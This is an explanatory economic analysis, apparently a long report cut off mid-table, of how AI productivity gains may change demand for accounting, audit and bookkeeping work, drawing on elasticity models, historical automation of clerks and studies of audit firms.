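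Practising professionals, unlike students, have clients, deadlines and reputations to protect. When the law firm Ashurst tested several AI tools, its lawyers wrote first drafts of briefs in about half the usual time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Gen AI Cut Lawyers’ Drafting Time in Half, UK’s Ashurst Says* (2024). The saving on a finished brief would be smaller, because a first draft is only part of the job. In an experiment with 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, one person with AI performed about as well as two people without it, the National Law Review reports. If that held for audit or tax work, it would matter most to firms that put several juniors on each job.

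In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters have proposed two experiments. They predict that automating part of an audit will make auditors less motivated and their judgement worse on the next task. A study that timed only the automated task would miss any such effect.

Most of these results come from tools that are now at least two years old. Newer models probably save more time and make fewer mistakes, but that could also lead people to check the output less.

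### Busier accountants and total demand

Even a perfect experiment on accountants would not show whether clients buy more accounting. In a hypothetical town with 120 businesses, five accountants have 20 clients each, and the other 20 businesses do their own books. One accountant starts using AI and now serves 31 businesses, 55% more than before. If the extra 11 came from the other four accountants, the total is still 100 clients, and those four now average about 17 each. A researcher who compared the AI user with the others would find a gap of about 80%, which is larger than the AI user's own gain because the others lost clients. If the 11 businesses had instead been doing their own books, the total would rise to 111 clients, but the AI user's records would look the same.

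It is similarly unclear whether extra work for existing clients is new demand. When an accountant spends the freed hours talking to the retailer's owners, the owners may be buying advice they used to go without. They may also be getting free advice they once paid for, or using the accountant in place of a consultant.

The randomised trials can't show how AI affects demand because the researchers decide how much work there is. Each law student had six assignments, and finishing early didn't bring more. No client had to decide whether to buy more work at a lower price. Measuring demand would take records of how many businesses buy accounting help, how many hours they buy and what they pay, before and after the tools arrive.

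## When does automation lower demand for experts?

Even without such records, the arithmetic is simple. AI reduces the hours each job takes, so accountants' total hours can rise only if clients buy enough extra work to more than make up for the reduction. The most obvious reason for clients to buy more is a lower price.

### From hours per job to total hours

If AI cuts a job from 100 hours to 70, each hour of work produces A = 100/70 ≈ 1.43 times as much as before.

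How far the price falls depends on pass-through, written θ, which is the percentage fall in price when output per hour rises by 1%. Because these changes compound, when output per hour rises to A times its old level, the price falls to A^(−θ) times its old level. If A is 1.43 and θ is 1, firms pass on the whole saving and the price falls to 1/1.43, or 70% of what it was. If θ is 0, the price stays the same.

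Clients then buy ε per cent more for each 1% cut in price, where ε is the price elasticity of demand. This compounds too, so the quantity rises to A^(θε) times its old level. Each job now takes 1/A of the hours it used to, so total human hours become A^(θε) × 1/A = A^(θε − 1) times their old level. Because A is greater than 1, they grow only if θ × ε is greater than 1.

| Price elasticity (ε) | Jobs sold, full pass-through | Hours worked, full pass-through | Hours worked, half pass-through |
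|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no change | −30% | −30% |
| 0.5 | +20% | −16% | −23% |
| 1 | +43% | no change | −16% |
| 1.5 | +71% | +20% | −9% |
| 2 | +104% | +43% | no change |

*Effect of cutting a job from 100 hours to 70.*

At an elasticity of 1.5, hours rise by 20% if firms pass on the whole saving. If they pass on half, the price falls by 16% instead of 30%, clients buy 31% more jobs instead of 71% more, and hours fall by about 9%. Firms that keep the savings from AI therefore limit the growth in demand that would have protected their employees' jobs. The firms still benefit, because their total fees rise by 9%. At an elasticity of zero, pass-through has no effect on hours and only determines how clients and firms split the savings.

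Pass-through can be well below 1 even when a firm bills only for the hours it works. In the furniture retailer's example, the tool saved 10 of 40 hours, so A was 1.33. But the bill fell only from $6,000 to $5,000, because the hours saved were the junior's, which were billed at the lowest rate. Pass-through was therefore about 0.63, and human hours would grow only if the elasticity of demand were above 1.6. If the firm cut its fee by only the $400 it saved in pay, pass-through would be about 0.24 and the elasticity would have to exceed 4.

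A saving of 30 hours in 100 is also larger than most workplaces have achieved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the usual productivity gain at 15% to 30% in workplace experiments and 20% to 60% in controlled studies. If clients buy no extra work, a 15% gain cuts hours by 13% and a 30% gain cuts them by 23%. The reported gains are for particular tasks, and the gain on a whole job is smaller. If data entry takes 30 of a job's 100 hours and a tool doubles its speed, the job still takes 85 hours.

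### Why demand stops growing

In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019), James Bessen assumed a competitive market in which the price equals the wage divided by output per hour, so productivity gains are fully passed through to prices. Employment then rises with productivity if the price elasticity of demand is above 1 and falls if it is below 1.

Bessen's evidence comes from manufacturing. Output per hour in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold in the nineteenth century, but people bought a hundred times as much cotton cloth, so the mills hired more workers. Productivity kept rising in the twentieth century, but employment fell sharply. The industry that wove cotton and synthetic cloth had more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Imports explain some of the loss, especially since the mid-1990s, but he attributes most of it to technology and changing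 demand.

By Bessen's rough estimates, the price elasticity of demand fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars. When cloth was expensive, a lower price let people buy a second shirt, and later curtains. Once they had enough of both, further price cuts increased sales very little.

The same thing could happen to a professional service. Suppose a town has 100 small businesses that might buy a monthly review of their finances from an accountant. The most that each owner would pay ranges evenly from nothing to $1,000. An accountant's hour costs $100, and competition makes firms pass on every saving.

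| Hours per review | Price | Clients | Total hours | Elasticity at this price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | $800 | 20 | 160 | 4 |
| 5 | $500 | 50 | 250 | 1 |
| 2 | $200 | 80 | 160 | 0.25 |
| 1 | $100 | 90 | 90 | 0.11 |

*An invented market for monthly financial reviews.*

Cutting the review from 8 hours to 5 brings in 30 clients and adds 90 hours of work. Cutting it further to 2 hours brings in another 30 clients, but total hours fall back to their original level. So an early rise in employment after accountants adopt AI would not mean the rise will last.

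Demand for accounting may not follow the same path as demand for cotton. Bessen fitted his curves to three goods that became very popular, and he warns that demand may follow a different pattern in markets affected by AI. But his explanation gives a useful test, which is how many potential clients go without a service because of its price. By that test, company tax returns belong at the bottom of the table, but advisory work may still be near the top.

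### The few estimates for accounting

Audit has the best estimates. Gerakos and Syverson (2013), in *Competition in the Audit Market*, studied which auditors American listed companies chose between 2008 and 2010. They knew the fee each company paid its auditor but not what other auditors would have charged, so they predicted the missing fees from the company's size, debts, industry and similar characteristics.

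The researchers also needed differences in fees that were unrelated to audit quality. One source was the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen in 2002, which raised fees most in the industries where Andersen had been strongest. Another was mergers between client companies, which left auditors with spare capacity and pushed fees down.

When an auditor's fee rose by 1%, the average chance of a company choosing that auditor fell by 1.5% to 1.7%. If the auditor was a Big Four firm that the company already used, the chance fell by only 0.05% to 0.1%. About 95% of companies kept the same auditor from one year to the next.

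The 1.6 estimate describes companies switching between auditors, so it doesn't apply to the whole market. If every auditor cut its fees by 30%, listed companies would still need one audit each, so the market-wide elasticity is about zero. Cutting an audit from 100 hours to 70 would therefore reduce auditors' total hours by the full 30%, unless they did more work on each audit. Putting 1.6 into the hours formula would wrongly predict a 24% increase.

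The low figure for existing clients is more relevant to pass-through. If raising the fee by 10% reduces an auditor's chance of keeping a client by 1% at most, the auditor is under little pressure to cut the fee when AI saves it time. Gerakos and Syverson (2017) conclude in a later article, *Audit firms face downward-sloping demand curves*, that the audit market is "far from perfectly competitive". Their estimates predate generative AI by more than a decade, and a client that knows its auditor uses AI may bargain harder.

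There is much less evidence on tax and bookkeeping. In *The Demand for Tax Return Preparation Services*, Dubin, Graetz and colleagues (1992) examined why American taxpayers hire someone to prepare their returns. How often the tax authority audited returns and imposed penalties both affected the decision, which suggests that some clients are buying protection as well as saved time. There appears to be no widely used estimate of the price elasticity of demand for tax preparation, bookkeeping or advisory work. Anyone who forecasts accounting jobs has to assume one, and the tables above show how much depends on that assumption.

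### What the formula omits

The formula describes an existing service that becomes cheaper, but AI can also make new services worth selling. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (Hasan, Oettl and Samila, 2025) compares AI with steam power and semiconductors, which made practical some uses that had previously cost too much. In accounting, an example is reviewing every lease in a shop chain. If nobody bought that service before, all the human hours it needs are additional.

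New tools also need people to run them. Hasan and his co-authors describe a Morgan Stanley tool that summarises client meetings and drafts the follow-up email in seconds, work that used to take an adviser 30 minutes. The tool depends on data systems, rules for managing the model's risks and an oversight group. A firm that counts only the half hour the adviser saves overstates A.

Better quality can raise demand without any cut in price. The retailer's owners might start paying for monthly accounts if they arrived a week earlier. An auditor might spend the 30 saved hours testing more invoices, which would improve the audit and leave total hours unchanged.

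Rising incomes and new businesses also add demand, but slowly. If the amount of accounting work grows by 2% a year for these reasons, it takes about 18 years to make up for a 30% cut in hours. The cut would hardly show in employment figures if it were spread over those 18 years, but employment would fall sharply if it came in three.

The formula's most important omission can make it overestimate demand for accountants. The formula assumes that every job still needs some human hours, but if AI does a whole service alone, that service needs none, however many clients buy it. Bessen acknowledged this but thought it would be rare for a decade or two. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 American census, he found only one, elevator operator, that disappeared largely because of automation. When he was writing, AI could do far less office work than it can now.

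*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates firms that can fill positions with either people or AI workers. With an elasticity of 1.5, unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points, even though the simple formula with full pass-through predicts more human work. This is probably because AI workers fill many of the jobs that growth creates. Displacement nearly vanished only when the elasticity was 4 or more. At 1.5, about 60% of the lost human jobs came from reduced hiring and the rest from layoffs. Because the firms are invented, the pattern is more useful than the exact figures.

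### Tasks and whole jobs

Whether AI will do whole jobs is therefore a separate question from how many tasks it can do. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, has forecast that most tasks of lawyers, accountants and other office workers will be "fully automated by an AI within the next 12 to 18 months", according to *The task is not the job* in Silicon Continent, the newsletter of London School of Economics economist Luis Garicano. Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu argue that even if such forecasts are right about tasks, the jobs will not necessarily disappear.

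Garicano uses the term "autonomy threshold" for the level of ability at which AI can complete a task alone, so that a person is no longer necessary. Silicon Continent's *A New Year's letter to a young person* explains why the change can be sudden. Until AI reaches the threshold, it makes workers with simple tasks more productive and richer, while the number of people and their working hours still limit how much of a service anyone can sell. Once AI passes the threshold, that limit disappears, the price collapses and these workers' labor loses its value.

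The threshold at which automation lowers demand for experts is higher for messy work, which mixes several tasks or depends on relationships. *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk he gave in July, divides jobs into three tiers. The first consists of clean tasks whose results are easy to check, and AI takes these jobs over quickly unless growing demand, regulation or a preference for human service protects them. Jobs in the second tier bundle tasks that are hard to separate, and those in the third depend on authority, initiative and relationships.

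An accounting firm has jobs in all three tiers. Sorting payments into accounts is close to the first. The second includes a manager who reviews a tax return, knows why the client replaced its shop floor and can explain the choice to the tax authority. The third includes the partner who wins the client and answers for the result. Garicano expects the first tier to hold only a few per cent of all jobs, but its share of accounting jobs could be much larger, because routine transaction work fills most of a bookkeeper's day.

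Second-tier jobs are at risk if firms find a way to separate their tasks. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job with two tasks, one of which AI can do. If the tasks are easy to separate (a weak bundle), AI takes over that task and the person keeps a narrower job, which reduces demand for labour if clients' demand is sufficiently inelastic. If the tasks are hard to separate (a strong bundle), AI improves the work but the person remains part of it. Garicano's example of a strong bundle is the work of radiologists, who besides reading scans talk to patients, consult surgeons and decide hard cases. Hospitals are hiring record numbers of radiologists, despite a 2016 prediction that AI would replace them.

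Accounting firms have already shown that some of their bundles of tasks are weak. A firm that sends its data entry to cheaper staff abroad has separated it from the rest of the job, and it can send the same files to software. The time spent on handovers also matters. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI tends to take over runs of neighbouring steps, and that it does less of a job when the steps it could do are scattered. Suppose AI can do three of the five steps in a month-end routine, and a person needs 15 minutes to check its work at each handover. If the three steps are consecutive, checking takes 15 minutes. If a human step separates each from the next, checking takes 45 minutes, which may use up all the time AI saves.

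### When one human step remains

If AI does nine-tenths of a job, the job could become better or simply need fewer people. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) make the case for a better job in *O-Ring Automation*. The paper is about work in which every step has to go well for the result to be worth anything, and its title refers to the rubber seal whose failure caused the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

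Gans and Goldfarb multiply the quality of the tasks together instead of adding them. Suppose a worker has 40 hours for four tasks, and ten hours on a task gives a quality of 1. Spending ten hours on each gives an output of 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If a machine does two of the tasks, also at a quality of 1, the worker can spend 20 hours on each of the other two and raise their quality to 2, so the output is 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4. The output would still be 1.44 if the machine's quality were only 0.6, and it would fall below the original 1 only if the machine's quality were below 0.5.

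If a worker divides h hours equally between n tasks, and each hour spent on a task adds a to its quality, the output is the product of the task qualities, (ah/n)^n. If machines of quality q take over k of the tasks, the output becomes q^k × (ah/(n − k))^(n − k). Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, calls the gain from concentrating on fewer tasks the "focus effect". It can make the remaining human work more valuable and raise the worker's pay. But because the qualities are multiplied, one badly done task lowers the whole output. With four tasks and ah = 4, a machine that does one task at a quality of 0.2 reduces the output from 1 to 0.47, even though the person does the other three better than before.

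The focus effect depends on whether extra time keeps improving the result. This is plausible for advice, since another two days with the rival shop's books might uncover a second problem as expensive as the overvalued stock. It is much less plausible for compliance work, because once a bank reconciliation is correct, more time can't improve it. If quality in the example can't rise above 1, automating the two tasks frees 20 hours but adds nothing to the output, and the number of jobs again depends on whether clients buy more.

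Gans and Goldfarb also assume that one worker does all the tasks. This describes a sole practitioner better than a firm in which juniors enter the data and managers review it. In such a firm, managers gain from better drafts, but AI takes over the juniors' tasks. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* similarly argues that bundling tasks can protect the top job while automation eliminates the less expert job that included the automated task.

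The protection also does not last for ever. Imas compares two jobs in which automating one more task would cost a company $10 million. In one job, 19 other human tasks would remain, so the company would still need the worker. In the other, it is the last human task, so automating it would save the whole salary. The incentive to automate grows as the human part of the job shrinks. An accountant's productivity and pay could rise for years before a firm decides that the last step is worth automating.

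### The Jevons argument

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that using coal more efficiently could increase total coal consumption by making more uses affordable. People who expect AI to create work for accountants often cite this "Jevons paradox". In the formula, it occurs when the elasticity is above 1 and firms pass on enough of the saving.

Software may be able to do accountants' work, whereas coal had no substitute in the furnace. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) therefore gives two conditions for the paradox to raise demand for an occupation. Clients must buy much more when prices fall, and firms must find it hard to replace people with technology. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily firms can make that replacement. At a value of 0.5, if software becomes 10% cheaper relative to staff, a firm uses only about 5% more software for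 each hour of human work. The higher the elasticity, the more of the extra demand goes to software.

A version of the paradox can apply to how one accountant divides the week. *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) shows that people who get better at a task spend more time on it only if they can substitute it for their other tasks. If each task has to reach a set standard, they finish it sooner and move on to other work. Data entry seems to fit this second case, since the accountants who used AI extensively in Choi and Xie's survey spent a smaller share of their time on it. Accountants who get better at giving advice could spend more time on it if clients accept more advice in place of other services.

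The best argument for growth is that many clients may be waiting for an accountant. *The fastest way to bring AI to accounting* (Orekoff, 2026) describes a profession with "more customers than it can serve". A firm with a waiting list can fill its freed hours without cutting its price, so total hours need not fall. But the list has to be long. If each client takes 70 hours instead of 100, a firm with 100 clients needs about 43 more to keep the same staff busy. Some clients that one firm turns away find another accountant, so adding up firms' waiting lists overstates unmet demand.

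In law, software that searches documents for lawsuits took over some of paralegals' work, yet Bessen reports that paralegal employment rose as the software market boomed. Cheaper searches may have led lawyers to examine more documents. This is only a modest precedent, since paralegals also do many other things and the software was much less capable than today's AI.

However, much of accounting is compliance work, and clients have no reason to buy more of it even if it gets cheaper. Business owners also have limited time to read reports and act on advice, however cheap it becomes. And an AI tool good enough to make an accountant's advice much cheaper may be good enough for some clients to use without the accountant.

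Advisory work would have to grow very strongly to make up for a fall in compliance work. Suppose 70% of a firm's hours are compliance work, with a price elasticity of demand of zero, and 30% are advisory work, with an elasticity of 1.5. If AI cuts the hours each job takes by 30% and the firm passes on the whole saving, compliance hours fall from 70 to 49 and advisory hours rise from 30 to 36, so total hours fall by 15%. To keep total hours the same, the elasticity of advisory work would have to be about 2.5, which is between Bessen's estimates for cotton in 1810 and steel in 1860. If the firm's hours were evenly split, 1.7 would be enough. If the firm with 70% compliance work passed on only half of its savings, the elasticity of advisory work would have to be about 5.

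## What did earlier automation do to bookkeepers and accountants?

Computers began taking over bookkeeping decades before generative AI, so past changes in bookkeepers' jobs and pay are a partial test of the arguments about demand. Those changes also depend on how much knowledge the remaining work requires, which the hours formula leaves out. Two occupations can lose similar tasks to software, yet one ends up with fewer, better-paid workers and the other with more, lower-paid workers.

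### Easy tasks and hard tasks

Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, explain the difference with a model in which every occupation is a bundle of tasks. A worker must be able to do every task that machines don't do. Anyone can do the generic tasks, such as greeting a customer. The others require varying amounts of expertise, and a worker who can do a hard task can also do all the easier ones. Only people who can do the hardest task not done by machines can therefore enter the occupation.

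Suppose there are 100 workers, one at each expertise level from 1 to 100, and the hardest task in a job requires level 60. Only 41 workers qualify. If software takes over the tasks up to level 30, the same 41 qualify, but they spend their time on harder work, produce more and earn more. If software takes over all the expert tasks, up to level 60, only generic tasks that anyone can do remain. All 100 workers then qualify, more people enter the job, and pay falls to the level of other jobs that need no expertise.

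In MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*, Thompson gives the example of taxi drivers, whose knowledge of local streets set them apart until satellite navigation made it unnecessary. As a result, the number of drivers rose and their wages fell.

Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did a lot of routine work that computers could do. Accounting clerks recorded transactions, reconciled bank statements and compiled tables, which were mostly the easier parts of their job. Once computers did those tasks, the problem-solving remained. Inventory clerks were left with counting, stocking and weighing, because their routine work was the harder part of the job, checking stock against specifications and computing prices.

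| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks, number | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −31% |
| Accounting clerks, hourly pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Inventory clerks, number | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Inventory clerks, hourly pay | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

*Employment and average pay in the United States, adjusted for inflation. "Accounting clerks" includes bookkeepers.*

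In 1980 inventory clerks earned more per hour than accounting clerks, but by 2018 they earned about a third less. Employers' spending on accounting clerks, roughly estimated by multiplying the number of clerks by their hourly pay, fell only about 5%, so the remaining clerks received most of the money that the others had earned.

### Testing the idea on 303 occupations

Two examples can't establish a pattern, so Autor and Thompson used the words in official job descriptions to measure expertise in every occupation. People in a trade develop special words for things they discuss often, so a word that is rare in general writing and appears mostly in one subject is a sign of expertise. "Elasticity" meets both conditions, while "pernicious" is rare but appears in writing on many subjects.

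Autor and Thompson scored the expertise of each occupation using a published guide that rates 140,000 English words by how often and how widely they appear in school and college texts. "Color" scores 61.0, while "luminance", which is about a thousand times rarer, scores 30.5. They reversed the scale so that rarer words count as more expert, averaged the scores of the words in each task description, and then averaged the task scores for each occupation. They also corrected the scores using a list of words familiar to fourth-graders, because words like "mop" are rare in books but describe work that takes little training.

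The measure predicts pay fairly well. An occupation one standard deviation higher in expertise paid about 18% more in 1980 and 36% more in 2018. The measure works badly for managers, whose job descriptions contain vague phrases such as "prepare plans". Managerial occupations with higher scores paid slightly less.

Autor and Thompson measured how jobs had changed by comparing a government dictionary of occupations from 1977 with its successor from 2018. The two documents rarely use the same wording, so the researchers used a language model to match tasks by meaning. File clerks, for instance, had stopped punching data onto cards and started entering it into computers. The researchers then compared the changes in tasks with changes in pay and employment across 303 occupations.

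When an occupation's average expertise rose by a tenth of a standard deviation over a decade but its number of tasks didn't change, its pay grew about 1.8% more and its employment about 5% less than in comparable occupations. A 10% increase in the number of tasks went with about 3% higher pay and 14% more jobs. Losing tasks therefore tended to reduce employment, even when the tasks were easy.

### Limits of the evidence

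On their own, changes in expertise explain only 2% to 4% of the variation in employment and pay growth across occupations. They help in understanding the direction of an effect, but they are a poor basis for forecasting the number of bookkeepers.

The employment result is also less secure than the pay result. Autor and Thompson ran a stricter test by calculating how each occupation's expertise would have changed if it had lost all the routine tasks it had in 1977. Pay moved as they expected. Employment showed no clear relationship to the calculated change until they excluded four occupations that had shrunk sharply, including telephone operators and textile machine operators. They argue that these jobs don't fit their model, which assumes that some human tasks always remain. That assumption is a reason to be careful in applying the model to bookkeeping, where AI might one day do nearly the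 whole job.

The model alone also doesn't explain why the United States lost half a million accounting clerks. In the example of 100 workers, automating the easy tasks leaves the same 41 qualified, so the model predicts that employment in such an occupation stays constant and falls only relative to occupations that have become easier to enter. The statistical tests also differ from the model, because they use the average expertise of an occupation's tasks, while in the model the hardest task determines who can enter.

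A simpler explanation is that businesses needed only so much bookkeeping. Autor and Thompson's model rules this out by assuming a price elasticity of demand above 1 for every occupation's work, but they acknowledge that demand for accounting clerks' work may have become saturated, as demand for cotton cloth did.

The rise in average pay may also overstate what individual clerks gained. Suppose an office has six clerks earning $10 an hour and four earning $18, an average of $13.20. If it lets three of the lower-paid clerks go, the average rises 10% to $14.57, though nobody got a raise. Autor and Thompson's analysis suggests that both the mix of workers and the pay of those who stayed changed, but their data can't separate the two precisely. They call their evidence "illustrative rather than definitive".

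### The spreadsheet, clerks and accountants

VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet program for personal computers, went on sale in 1979 and automated arithmetic that clerks had done on paper. If a furniture retailer's landlord raised the rent, a clerk with a paper budget had to erase and recalculate every monthly total and profit figure that depended on it. A spreadsheet did this at once. Spreadsheets also made it practical to calculate what would happen if sales fell by 10% or the shop opened on Sundays, which might not have been worth an afternoon of a clerk's time before.

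The number of clerks fell between 1980 and 2018, which fits the first half of the popular account that the spreadsheet destroyed clerks' jobs and created accountants' jobs. But the spreadsheet was only one cause, since businesses also adopted accounting packages, electronic payments and outside payroll services in those years. Clerks' share of all American jobs fell by more than half, because their number shrank while total employment grew by more than half.

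In the European Union, by contrast, the number of accounting clerks was relatively stable in the years after 2012 and stood at about 6 million in 2022, roughly 3% of workers, according to *Accounting clerks* (2023) from Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training. This group is broader than the American category of bookkeepers, since it includes payroll and mortgage clerks. But European businesses could buy much the same software, so the availability of software can't by itself determine how many clerks a country employs.

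Office and administrative employment in the United States continued to shrink, falling by more than 2 million jobs between 2016 and 2021, with the largest losses among financial clerks and secretaries, according to the Conference Board's *Decline in office and administrative support work suggests certain tasks and skills* (2022). Because the period includes the pandemic, it is hard to say how much of the loss was due to automation.

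Accountants generally have a degree and are a separate occupation from clerks, so combining the two would hide how they differ. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now counts slightly more accountants and auditors than clerks, but its clerk count comes from a different survey than the 1.11 million in the table, so the two clerk figures aren't comparable. According to Strategic Finance's *The Looming Bookkeeper Shortage*, the Bureau had projected that employment would fall 4% for bookkeepers and rise 6% for accountants over the decade to 2028. In that forecast, which predates generative AI, the trend described in the popular account continues.

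Even if the number of accountants grew while the number of clerks fell, spreadsheets may not have been the cause. The American economy more than doubled between 1980 and 2018, and a larger economy has more businesses with more complicated finances. New rules unrelated to spreadsheets also added work. After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting. Job titles changed too. A bookkeeper who learned to analyse the accounts and became a "staff accountant" would lower the count of clerks and raise the count of accountants.

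Friedman, Sutherland and Vetter, in *Technological Investment and Accounting*, find that corporate investment in software is associated with slower growth in jobs and wages for accounting majors than for other business majors, especially those in finance. Accounting majors with a minor in technology did better, and older workers did worse. As the pay gap with finance widened, fewer students chose accounting. These results are relative, so jobs and wages for accounting majors may still have grown.

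UCLA Anderson Review reports that employers facing a shortage of accountants preferred investing in technology to raising starting salaries. This substitution differed from the one that displaced clerks, because firms kept their accountants and used software to avoid competing harder for new ones.

### Tax software

Consumer tax programs such as TurboTax, which date from the 1980s, take users through questions in everyday language, choose the forms and do the arithmetic. Knowing which rules apply was the expert part of preparing a simple return, so these programs seem more like satellite navigation for taxi drivers than spreadsheets for clerks. But the people they enabled to do this work were often taxpayers preparing their own returns, and employment statistics don't count that work.

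The number of paid preparers would be a poor measure of how consumer tax software affected demand for their services. Preparers have their own software, which lets each complete more returns, so their number could fall even if they kept every client. The share of returns that paid preparers complete would be more informative, but changes in tax law also affect it. In 2017, for example, Congress made many returns simpler by nearly doubling the standard deduction, a fixed amount that taxpayers can subtract instead of listing their individual deductions.

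Tax software did not eliminate paid tax preparation. American households still pay accounting and tax firms billions of dollars every tax season, about four decades after the first consumer programs came out. How much they would pay without the software is unknown.

### Machine learning in audit firms

In the early 2010s, audit firms started investing in machine learning, software that finds patterns in data. They used it to flag unusual transactions, match orders with invoices and read leases. Machine learning is the closest precedent for generative AI in accounting, and two groups of researchers have reached opposite conclusions about its effect on jobs. Both used the résumés of audit firms' employees to see when the firms hired AI specialists.

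*How Does Artificial Intelligence Shape Audit Firms?* (Law and Shen, 2024) followed 648 American offices of 163 audit firms from 2011 to 2019. After an office hired its first AI specialist, its number of auditors rose by 4.3% relative to offices without one. The increase was 4.7% for junior auditors and 3.3% for mid-level auditors, with no clear change among senior auditors or tax advisers. The offices' job advertisements also became slightly more likely to ask for cognitive skills such as problem-solving.

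Audit quality improved. Offices with AI specialists made fewer mistakes in warning that a client might not survive the next year, and their clients had fewer serious restatements (corrections to published accounts). But Law and Shen found no sign that fees fell. The 11 audit partners they interviewed gave several reasons, including the cost of the technology, higher pay and the continuing need to meet audit standards.

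The study that Law and Shen set out to challenge compares the 36 largest American audit firms, rather than their individual offices, from 2010 to 2019. Firms that had increased their share of AI specialists by one standard deviation more than others over three years had a 5% lower likelihood of restatements. Their fees were 0.9% lower after one year and 2.1% lower after three.

Accounting staff numbers at these firms did not change significantly for the first two years, but were 3.6% lower after three years and 7.1% lower after four. The whole reduction was among juniors, whose numbers were 5.7% lower after three years and 11.8% after four. Such a delay is plausible, because a firm has to build a tool, train people to use it and then adjust its next rounds of graduate hiring. On that timetable, tools that firms bought in 2023 would not noticeably reduce staff until 2026 or 2027.

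Law and Shen object that jobs can grow more slowly without falling. If one firm grows from 1,000 auditors to 1,100 and another, with more AI, grows to 1,060, the second has displaced nobody but employs 40 fewer people than it might have. This explains only part of the disagreement, because Law and Shen also find that offices with AI staff employ more auditors than offices without them. They add that the earlier result weakens unless the calculation controls for both firm size and Big Four status, which are closely related.

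Law and Shen's own result has a similar weakness. An office that is winning clients may hire AI specialists and auditors at the same time, in which case AI did not cause the growth. They tried to rule this out by using the local supply of people with computing degrees to predict which offices would hire AI staff. They still found an increase in auditors, but the estimate implies that hiring one AI specialist more than doubles the number of auditors in an office. An effect that large is hard to believe, and suggests that places with many computing graduates differ in other ways that affect audit offices.

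The evidence on audit quality is stronger than the evidence on jobs, because both studies found fewer errors. The jobs evidence supports only the conclusions that machine learning did not cause audit employment to collapse before generative AI, and that it changed the number of juniors most, whether up or down.

Research on clients' own use of AI is also mixed. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *AI and the accounting profession* describes research on about 6,800 listed companies that used forerunners of generative AI. For each AI specialist a company hired, it advertised about five fewer jobs requiring accounting skills. Its annual report came out about five days sooner, and its audit costs fell by roughly $425,000 for a typical company. But Park, Wu and colleagues' *Client AI Adoption and Auditing*, which identified AI users from the text of annual filings between 2010 and 2022, found no systematic change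 in audit fees. The studies may disagree because they identified AI users differently, and mentioning AI in an annual report takes much less commitment than hiring someone to build it.

### Does the pattern apply to generative AI?

Earlier software followed fixed rules. It could match a payment of $4,100 to a bill for $4,100, but a person had to work out why a payment of $3,900 had arrived instead. Generative AI can search the emails, find the agreed discount, propose the correction and write to the supplier. It also researches tax questions and drafts explanations for clients. After 1980, software left tasks like these to accounting clerks, which made their remaining work more valuable.

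Autor and Thompson mostly describe automation that starts with the easiest tasks and moves up. Tests of AI on month-end accounting don't show that order, since the best models scored about as well at explaining variances as at data entry. If AI takes over hard and easy tasks together, bookkeepers' pay could fall, as it did for inventory clerks and taxi drivers, even though computers raised bookkeepers' pay earlier.

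However, AI is not yet reliable enough for that to have happened. When a tool drafts the explanation but is sometimes wrong, a person still has to judge whether it is right, which may be the hardest part of the job. In Choi and Xie's study, experienced accountants gained more, as one would expect if expertise were still scarce. The trials with law students found the opposite pattern, which would make it easier for less expert people to enter the field.

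Licensing also limits who can enter the field. Someone with a good AI tool but no CPA licence still can't sign the audit of a listed company. Bookkeeping has no such barrier, so if AI makes the expert tasks easy, bookkeepers would face new competitors, including their own clients, well before auditors would.

The speed of a decline affects whether firms have to dismiss people. The number of accounting clerks fell by about 1% a year between 1980 and 2018. Thompson told MIT Sloan that companies can manage such a decline by not replacing people who leave. The same total decline over five years would be more than 7% a year. If fewer people than that left voluntarily, firms would have to dismiss others.

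## Are clients doing the work themselves?

Clients can use the same AI models as the firms that serve them. A client who wants to pay outside experts less has three options. The client can do the work alone with AI, like a taxpayer who asks a chatbot which deductions she can claim and then files her own return. A company can give the work to its own specialists. Or the client can keep buying the service, but from a cheaper outside firm.

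The effect on demand for experts depends on who does the work instead. A taxpayer who does it alone uses no expert time. A company that brings its tax work in-house still needs tax accountants, though perhaps fewer. A client who switches firms mostly moves work from one group of experts to another. For a statutory audit, switching firms is the only one of these options available.

### When bringing work in-house pays

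*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) gives a simple formula for a client's make-or-buy decision, the choice between doing work itself and buying it. A company needs q jobs of one kind each year, and an outside firm charges p for each. Doing a job in-house costs c in staff time and computing. The company must also spend F each year to keep the skill, for instance on training, software and a supervisor, however few jobs there are.

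A company that needs q jobs a year spends q × p if it buys them at price p each. Doing them in-house costs F + q × c, where F is the fixed annual cost and c is the cost of each job. The two costs are equal at q* = F / (p − c), and a company with more jobs than that saves money by bringing the work in-house.

Suppose a shop chain files 240 sales tax returns a year. An outside firm charges $500 a return. Doing the work in-house costs $300 a return, plus $60,000 a year to maintain the skill. Each in-house return saves $200, so the chain would need to file 300 a year to recover the $60,000. It files fewer than that, so it hires the outside firm.

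| | F | p | c | Threshold | Cost of buying | Cost of doing it inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $60,000 | $500 | $300 | 300 | $120,000 | $132,000 |
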